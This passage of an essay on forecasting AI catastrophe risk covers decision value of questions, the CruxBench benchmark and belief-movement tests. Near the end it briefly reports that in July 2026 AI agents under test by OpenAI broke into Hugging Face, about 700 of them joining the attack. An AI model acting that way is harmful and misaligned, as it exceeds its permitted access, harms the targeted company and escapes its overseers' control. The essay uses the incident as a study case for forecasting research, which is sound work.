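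Still, the 5% figure applies to a single question. Participants gave no forecasts for combinations of answers, so nobody knows how much disagreement a whole set would remove. Ten questions would together remove about 40% if each removed 5% of the remaining disagreement, but only 5% if they overlapped completely. Rosenberg and colleagues add that better questions may exist, and that the sceptics' low starting point limits how far they can expect to move.

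The third explanation is that the groups disagree about the longer term. The organisers also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes, which added the loss of half the population and a severe fall in human well-being. The concerned group's median probability for at least one of these outcomes was 35% by 2100 and 40% over the next thousand years, while the sceptics' medians were 7.6% and 30%. In percentage points, the groups are further apart on the wider set than on existential catastrophe by 2100, and the gap narrows only over the thousand years. When the gap is measured as a ratio, most of the convergence comes from widening the set. So the thousand-year result doesn't show that the groups agree about extinction and disagree only about when it will happen.

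The last explanation is that the two groups reason differently. Sceptics relied more on past rates of change and distrusted arguments with many steps, while the concerned group thought history was a poor guide to machines more intelligent than people. This explanation fits the finding that neither group would react much if the other side's experts changed their minds. It is also hard to test with questions about AI, because the two groups would interpret the same answer differently.

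*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* describes Robert Aumann's theorem that rational people with identical priors cannot disagree once their posteriors and their rationality are common knowledge. These participants could read each other's forecasts for eight weeks and still disagreed. We would expect this if their priors differed from the start, and many philosophers doubt the assumption of identical priors.

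Modest changes of belief seem to be common in adversarial collaborations. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of scholars who had taken part in them, about 34% reported that someone's beliefs had changed, 24% reported no change, and 41% said it was complicated.

### Questions that would change a decision

People who disagree about a probability may still agree about what to do. One sceptic in the AI project argued that governments should respond in the same way whether the chance of AI killing 60% of humanity was 1% or 25%. If he is right, a question whose answer moved someone between those two figures would have no value for choosing that response.

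The decision value of a question is the expected loss from acting now minus the expected loss from acting after learning the answer. Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer set out this calculation in 1961, and Ronald Howard developed it in a 1966 article on the value of information.

Suppose a catastrophe would cost 100, and a precaution that costs 20 would prevent it. With P(U) at 10%, doing nothing has an expected loss of 10, so the precaution isn't worth buying. It becomes worthwhile when P(U) exceeds 20%.

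- **Rare decisive.** A Yes raises P(U) to 90%, so the precaution saves 90 − 20 = 70. The chance of a Yes is 1%, which makes the question worth 0.70.
- **Middling.** A Yes raises P(U) to 25%, so the precaution saves 5. The chance of a Yes is 20%, which makes the question worth 1.0.
- **Common weak and required step.** A Yes raises P(U) to 11% or 17.9%. Neither is above 20%, so both questions are worth nothing.

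For comparison, learning U itself would be worth 8, because the decision maker would pay 20 only in the 10% of futures that need it. The order of the questions depends heavily on the price of the precaution:

| Cost of the precaution | Rare decisive | Common weak | Middling | Required step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.06 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 1.40 | 3.42 |
| 15 | 0.75 | 0 | 2.00 | 1.58 |
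| 20 | 0.70 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 30 | 0.60 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the precaution costs less than 10, the decision maker should already be paying for it, so a question is useful only if a No would let her stop. The required step is the most useful question in this case. As the precaution gets more expensive, she needs a stronger warning to justify it, and eventually only the rare decisive question can provide one.

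The calculation also depends on how well the precaution works. If it prevented only half the loss, it would be worth its cost of 20 only when P(U) exceeded 40%. The middling question would then have no value, and the rare decisive question would be worth 0.25. Delay can also make the middling question worthless. If waiting for the answer raised the cost from 20 to 26, the precaution would be worthwhile only when P(U) exceeded 26%, and a Yes to the middling question raises P(U) only to 25%.

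### Questions that are useful only together

A question with a decision value of zero on its own can still be worth keeping, because it can add value when combined with another question. At a cost of 20, the required step is worth nothing alone and the middling question is worth 1.0, but the pair is worth 2.42 if they are independent given U. A Yes to both has a probability of 12.4% and raises P(U) to 39.5%, well above the threshold. If the middling question resolves Yes but the required step resolves No, P(U) is 1.3%, and the decision maker avoids acting on a false alarm.

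Overlap between questions also affects their decision value. When the precaution costs 30, one middling question is worth nothing, but two independent ones are worth 1.0, because two Yeses raise P(U) to 50%. The rare decisive question is worth 0.60. If the two middling questions resolve on the same event, they are worth nothing even together.

### Paying for questions

A question is worth asking for a decision only if its decision value exceeds the cost of writing, forecasting and monitoring it. If the loss of 100 stands for $100 million and the precaution costs $20 million, the middling question is worth $1 million. If the loss is $1 million and the precaution costs $200,000, the question is worth $10,000, which might pay for a few interviews and some forecasts.

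The larger studies took far more work than that. If the median hours are typical, participants in the adversarial collaboration worked about 1,200 hours in total, not counting the organisers' time. McCaslin and colleagues say their full procedure is best suited to particularly valuable topics with plenty of money for research. For a smaller decision, it makes more sense to work out the threshold first, then ask forecasters only about events that could move P(U) across it, alone or in combination.

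The cost of monitoring is easy to leave out of the budget because it comes later. In the example's units, monitoring that costs 0.1 a year uses up the middling question's entire value in ten years. Following several questions may cost little more than following one if a single annual report can settle them all. The order of the questions also matters because some answers make the remaining questions unnecessary. After a No to the required step, even a Yes to the middling question would leave P(U) at 1.3%, so a decision maker with a threshold of 20% can stop monitoring that question.

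## How to check afterwards whether the questions were informative

All the scores so far use forecasts people make before a question resolves. Afterwards we can measure how far the answer moved people's beliefs, but the movement after a single answer is poor evidence of how good the question was.

### Why one resolution is not enough

A No to the middling question has a divergence of 0.013 bits and a Yes has 0.133 bits, while the question's expected information is 0.037 bits. To calculate the expected information, an observer who sees the forecaster's beliefs before and after one answer also needs to know P(C) and how the other answer would have changed those beliefs.

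The solution is to average over many questions. Each answer then turns up about as often as its probability implies, and the average observed divergence approaches the average expected information. This average can be used to score the question writer, or the method that produced the questions, but not to identify which questions were good.

To bring the standard error down to a tenth of the average, we would need about 28 independent questions like the required step, 170 like the middling question, or 9,500 like the rare decisive one. The last number is so large because nearly all of the rare question's divergence comes from an answer that occurs one time in a hundred.

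### How CruxBench works

Dai and colleagues applied this averaging to AI models in CruxBench, published in September 2026. They started with 108,101 markets on Polymarket and kept 293 Yes/No questions, each from a market that lasted at least 60 days and attracted at least $10,000 in trading. They left out sports, cryptocurrency and weather. The 293 questions served as ultimate questions, and the rest of the procedure had four steps:

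1. The researchers picked a random window of up to 30 days in the life of each market, starting no earlier than September 2025 so that the models could not have learned the outcome in training.
2. Each of eight models received up to ten news articles from before the window, and wrote one indicator question that should resolve within it. The models could not search the web.
3. A separate AI model with access to a news archive decided the answer and when it became known.
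4. The researchers averaged the market's price over the 24 hours before that moment and the 24 hours after it, and calculated the divergence between the two.

A question that the resolver couldn't settle scored zero, so a model gained nothing by writing vague questions. The researchers checked about 20 questions from each model by hand and agreed with the resolver on both the answer and the timing in 92.6% of cases.

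| Question writer | Divergence in bits (95% range) | Entropy reduction in bits | Average price move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.016 (0.009–0.023) | 0.017 | 2.7 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.014 (0.007–0.020) | 0.011 | 2.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.013 (0.007–0.019) | 0.009 | 2.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 0.012 (0.003–0.020) | 0.014 | 2.0 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.012 (0.005–0.018) | 0.007 | 2.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.010 (0.005–0.016) | 0.009 | 1.9 |
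| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.010 (0.005–0.015) | 0.010 | 1.9 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.009 (0.005–0.013) | 0.011 | 1.9 |
| Random timing | 0.007 (0.006–0.009) | 0.009 | 1.9 |
| Best moment in hindsight | 0.129 (0.100–0.157) | 0.199 | 13.1 |

"Random timing" is the score of a question that resolves at a randomly chosen hour, regardless of what it asks. Only the first three models beat it at the 5% significance level, and the tests don't correct for comparing eight models. The hindsight figure uses the largest move in each window, including moves nobody could have foreseen, so it is an upper bound that no model should be expected to reach. The best model scored about an eighth of it.

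More capable models wrote better questions. The correlation between a model's score and its place on Epoch AI's index of general capability was 0.90. Models that forecast the 293 outcomes more accurately also scored higher. But the study tested only eight models, and the weakest three had training data that ended in 2021 or 2023, so they also knew less about the world of late 2025. Dai and colleagues gave every model the same articles to reduce this difference, but acknowledge that doing so doesn't remove it.

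### Did the answers help anyone forecast?

A price can jump even when the news isn't good evidence about the outcome, so Dai and colleagues ran a second check. Three smaller AI models forecast each ultimate question as of the start of the window, first with only the news articles and then with one indicator question and its eventual answer added. For indicator questions from Claude Opus 4.6, this addition improved the models' average Brier score from 0.198 to 0.176.

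Questions from all eight writers improved the forecasters' Brier score, but some writers' questions did not help the forecasters rank outcomes that happened above those that didn't. These included GPT-5.4's, although it ranked third in the table. Dai and colleagues found that many of its high-scoring questions were about announcements or statements of intent, which can move a market without committing anyone to act. The correlation between a writer's score and the forecasters' Brier performance was 0.65. With eight writers, a correlation must exceed about 0.71 to be significant at the 5% level, so this result is suggestive at best.

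A cruder check gave a much weaker result. The researchers pooled the 2,152 indicator questions that the resolver could settle and compared their answers with how the ultimate questions resolved. The indicator had resolved Yes in 32.4% of cases where the ultimate question did too, and in 29.5% of cases where it didn't. The difference is not statistically significant, and the likelihood ratio is 1.10, about the same as for our common weak question. For the three strongest writers, the ratios were between 1.35 and 1.44.

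These ratios probably understate how informative the questions were, because pooling treats every Yes as a sign that U will happen. One model generated a question about whether the members of NewJeans would appeal against a court ruling, and a Yes would presumably have made their return less likely. If a Yes raised P(U) for half the questions in a set and lowered it for the other half, the set could score zero even if every question was highly informative. A question writer can avoid this by recording in advance which answer should raise P(U).

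### What a price move leaves out

CruxBench credits the indicator with the whole price change over the two days. On a randomly chosen day, the price moves enough to score 0.007 bits, which is over 40% of the best model's score. It seems fairer to subtract this baseline from a writer's score, which leaves about 0.009 bits for Claude Opus 4.6. The problem is worse for the 64.2% of questions that resolved No. In many of these cases nothing happened at the deadline, so the score reflects only traders' reactions to other things.

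The two middle columns of the table show how noisy the results are. Average divergence and average entropy reduction would agree given enough questions, but here GPT-5.4 ranks third on divergence and sixth on entropy reduction, while GPT-3.5 Turbo rises from last to fourth. No model significantly beats random timing on entropy reduction. Dai and colleagues chose divergence because it varies less when updates are small, and it had the lower variance in 78 of their 121 simulated settings. Divergence is a sensible choice, but the ranking of the models is provisional.

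News that traders anticipate also goes uncounted, as with the charges in the Louvre case, and so does most evidence that builds up slowly. In the earlier example of ten quiet years, P(U) falls by 5.8 points, but only 0.4 points of that comes in the tenth year. Someone who measured beliefs just before and just after the end of the decade would miss nearly all of the fall.

The answers to Claude Opus 4.6's questions helped the three forecasting models much more than they helped the market. The expected squared change in a belief equals the expected improvement in its Brier score, and the market's average squared change around those questions was 0.004. The models' Brier scores improved by 0.022. This may be partly because the models were working from month-old information, so they could learn from an answer what traders had learned gradually. The models were also much less accurate than the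 market to begin with.

A longer gap between the two measurements would capture more of the slow evidence, but also more unrelated news. The method would still work only for questions that traders care about and that resolve within months. There is no liquid market on whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100, so for long-run risks like this we have to ask people for their forecasts before and after, and those forecasts may not move by sensible amounts.

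### The belief-movement test

*Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) gives a way to check whether the questions were informative without knowing what the right forecasts were. It defines movement as the sum of the squared changes in a person's probability, P, and uncertainty as P × (1 − P), which is 0.25 when P is 50% and zero when P is 0% or 100%. If the person updates by Bayes' rule, her expected movement equals her expected fall in uncertainty.

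The proof for one update from P to P' uses the fact that P' averages to P. Writing E for the average over possible answers:

expected movement = E[(P' − P)²] = E[P'²] − P²

expected fall in uncertainty = P(1 − P) − E[P'(1 − P')] = E[P'²] − P²

In their example, a person watches two coin tosses and estimates the chance that both land heads. She starts at 25%, where her uncertainty is 3/16. If the first toss is tails, she drops to 0% and stays there, for a total movement of 1/16. If it is heads, she rises to 50% and then goes to either 100% or 0%, for a total of 5/16. The average movement is 3/16, the same as her initial uncertainty.

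Uncertainty can't fall below zero, so a forecaster's starting uncertainty limits how much movement she should expect over her whole life, even if U never resolves. At 10% the limit is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. A swing from 10% to 25% adds 0.15² = 0.0225 of movement, so four such swings reach the limit. If she goes back and forth every year, she has either had an unlucky run of news or is reacting to weak evidence.

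One person's record will rarely show that they updated badly. If they start at 10%, their total movement would have to exceed 1.8 before we could say that good updating had less than a 5% chance of producing it. The test is more useful across many people and many unrelated questions. If everyone on a panel doubles their estimate after the same event, that counts as one observation, and it can look like excess movement even if they are all right.

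Too much movement usually means that people overreact to new evidence or forget what they learned earlier. Too little suggests that they underreact or give too much weight to what they already believe. The test can also catch errors that calibration misses. Someone who remembers only the latest piece of evidence can be perfectly calibrated, in that things she calls 70% likely happen 70% of the time, but her beliefs will move far too much. However, someone who never changes her mind passes the test, since her movement and her fall in uncertainty are both zero.

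### How much people's beliefs move

Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to 3,408 volunteers who had forecast 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. Their beliefs moved 20% more than the fall in uncertainty justified. This excess seems to be partly a personal trait. Among people who made more forecasts than average, excess movement in the first half of a year had a correlation of 0.71 with excess movement in the second half. The organisers paid people for taking part, not for accuracy, so the 20% figure may be too high for forecasters with more at stake. Prices on Betfair, a betting exchange, moved only about 1% too much once the researchers excluded very small trades.

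The excess is much larger in other settings. Brown and Chan (2025) found in *How Much Can I Make?* that people's beliefs about their future wages moved about five times as much as their uncertainty fell. The paper's simulations suggest that measurement error alone is unlikely to explain the excess.

A rough version of the same test works on the CruxBench table, with divergence replacing squared changes and entropy replacing P × (1 − P). Across the eight models, divergence averages 0.012 bits and entropy reduction averages 0.011 bits, so there is no sign that traders overreacted. This evidence is weak because different models' questions often resolved on the same event.

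Random error in people's answers is a serious problem for long-run forecasts. If each answer has an independent error with a standard deviation of two percentage points, each repeat of the question adds 0.0008 to expected movement. Asking monthly for ten years would add 0.096, more than the lifetime limit for a forecaster at 10%. So anyone monitoring a long-run risk should ask less often, or look at group averages, where much of the error cancels.

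An average near the right level can hide mistakes in both directions. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, gave 500 people evidence of 16 different strengths about which of two equally likely states was true. People overreacted to evidence with a likelihood ratio below about 1.8 and underreacted to stronger evidence. The fitted curve is

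log of the ratio people act on = 0.88 × (log of the true ratio)^0.76

using natural logarithms. If forecasters treated our four questions the same way, they would end up here:

| Answer | True likelihood ratio | Ratio acted on | Correct P(U) | Their P(U) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common weak, Yes | 1.11 | 1.17 | 11% | 11.5% |
| Middling, Yes | 3 | 2.6 | 25% | 22% |
| Rare decisive, Yes | 81 | 15 | 90% | 63% |
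| Required step, No | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.44% | 1.3% |

The participants were judging a simple laboratory task from a prior of 50%, so applying the curve to a catastrophe with a prior of 10% is a large extrapolation. But if it holds even roughly, scores based on people's observed reactions will be too high for weak questions and too low for strong ones. Choosing questions by feel has a similar problem, because participants who could buy evidence bought too many weak signals and too few strong ones.

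Augenblick and colleagues found the same pattern in sports betting and in options on the American stock market. Months before an option expired, prices moved back and forth although traders were learning very little. Near expiry, when news was more informative, prices moved too little. A question about 2100 is much further from resolution than anything in their data. If the pattern extends that far, we should expect forecasts to move too much in response to ordinary news.

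### Do people update as they said they would?

A forecaster who gives P(U|C) as 25% is committing herself to an estimate of about 25% for U if C resolves Yes. Other news will arrive in the meantime, but if she is a good Bayesian, it should not move her estimate up or down on average. Across many questions with independent answers, her estimates after a Yes should therefore average about the same as the conditional forecasts she gave beforehand.

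Suppose that forecasters start at 10%, say they would move to 25% if certain events happened, and are at 16% on average after those events happen. They have moved 40% of the distance they said they would. One possible reason is that they pictured a dramatic version of each event, and what happened was the mildest version that still counted. It is also worth checking whether forecasters moved as far as they said they would when the events didn't happen. Those updates are probably easier to forget, because nothing prompts forecasters to revise when a question expires without an event.

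No published comparison of promised and actual updates on a long-run risk has turned up. The raw material for several exists:

- The 22 participants in the adversarial collaboration on AI risk recorded in 2023 how they would respond to questions that resolve by 2030.
- The public series that McCaslin and colleagues opened on Metaculus collects conditional forecasts of extinction from AI.
- METR (2025) ran a pilot survey with the Forecasting Research Institute, in which eight experts and ten superforecasters predicted how fast AI would progress, and with what effects on society, given several hypothetical results about AI's ability to do AI research.

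A fourth study shows that a condition can be met sooner than forecasters expect. In a July 2025 post about biological risks, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that AI had crossed one critical threshold early that year, though most of its experts had not expected this before 2030. Asking the same experts again would show whether they now hold the views their earlier answers implied.

### The 2022 tournament

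The best long-run record so far comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. From June to October 2022, 169 experts and superforecasters answered questions about threats to humanity and tried to persuade each other, earning money if they succeeded. The median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. Few people changed their minds. Some participants later blamed the format, and one recalled waiting more than a week for replies to written comments.

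That is evidence about how people respond to arguments. Evidence about events came later, in the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, after 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. Both groups had expected green hydrogen and carbon capture to advance faster than they did, and both underestimated AI. The table gives the probabilities they had assigned to what AI systems actually achieved:

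| Result | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |

We can read the last column as likelihood ratios in favour of the experts' view of AI progress. Multiplying the four ratios together, which gives about 65, would overstate the evidence because all four results reflect the same rapid improvement in language models. Together, they may be only slightly stronger evidence than one of them alone. They also concern how fast AI improves, which is only part of the disagreement about whether it will cause a catastrophe.

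Across all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters did no better than a rule that assumed nothing would change. The institute also compared forecasters' accuracy on these questions with their estimates of long-run risk, and the correlations were all close to zero.

This result is weak evidence about who is right, because the questions were poorly suited to testing that. According to a reader of the announcement, who quotes the tournament's report, the participants most and least worried about AI agreed surprisingly closely on 45 shorter-run indicators. If both sides expect the same events, no answer can favour one side much. The next questions resolve in 2030, and at least one of them could provide better evidence. Experts gave a 9% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists,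 and superforecasters gave 1%. A Yes would favour the experts' view by 9 to 1, while a No would hardly favour either group.

The institute's summary compares participants' accuracy with their long-run forecasts, but it doesn't report how their estimates of extinction risk changed after the 38 answers came in. So the tournament has not yet tested whether its questions were informative about U.

### Before and after the incidents of 2026

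To check for that kind of change, researchers have to ask the same people the same long-run question repeatedly. In the interview that Rodriguez and Harris published, Karger pointed out that economists have regularly surveyed forecasters about inflation and growth since the 1960s. He suggested tracking beliefs about existential risk in a similar way. His institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which it plans to continue for three years.

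*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes the panel's eighth wave, in which panelists for the first time answered a question from the first wave again, about how much AI will affect society by 2040. A change in their answers would show that views had moved over the year, but not which events moved them. In the ninth wave, described in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the institute asked about the chance that AI directly causes a catastrophe killing more than 10% of the world's population, and about smaller harms.

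The institute published that wave before the public learned of a series of AI security incidents. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) found that about 700 agents had joined the attack. Long-run forecasts from shortly before and shortly after this surprising event could have provided a natural experiment, but no later wave with the same questions has turned up.

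*Safety Takes a Back Seat*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, surveyed national security leaders about AI and has the same gap. 61% of them put the probability of an AI-induced catastrophe at or above the level they would accept for the sake of American leadership in AI. The lead author, Mariami Tkeshelashvili, notes that the incidents all happened after the survey closed, and says she is sure they would have influenced the results. Nobody seems to have gone back to the respondents to check her prediction.

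The incidents also don't clearly match the questions people had written about warning signs. Many of those questions required deaths or heavy damage, but the incidents were break-ins. The closest match is probably McCaslin and colleagues' question about power-seeking AI, which counts hacking but also requires a costly attempt by developers to stop the system. A break-in demonstrates only some of the abilities in the METR question. No ruling on either question has turned up. Even after a clear Yes, it would be uncertain whether to raise or lower the estimated risk, since worried participants in the adversarial collaboration had said that a severe warning would reassure them.

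A panel could still repeat the ninth wave's questions now, although other news has arrived since July. It would need to use the same answer format. When the tournament's organisers surveyed the public, asking for odds instead of percentages lowered estimates of extinction by six orders of magnitude, according to a commenter on the announcement. One of the institute's employees replied that the size of the effect had surprised them. The comparison should also include only people who answered both times, because dropouts could change a group's average even if nobody changed their mind. In the tournament, 51% of the experts and 19% of the superforecasters dropped out.

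For future events, the organiser should record P(U), P(C) and both conditional forecasts at the start. They should ask for P(U) again shortly after the question resolves, and again a few months later, when any overreaction has had time to fade. Asking about a risk that the event shouldn't affect, such as an asteroid strike, would show whether forecasters had just become gloomier about everything. Forecasters should not see their earlier conditional forecasts until they have answered, because some would repeat the earlier number just to be consistent.
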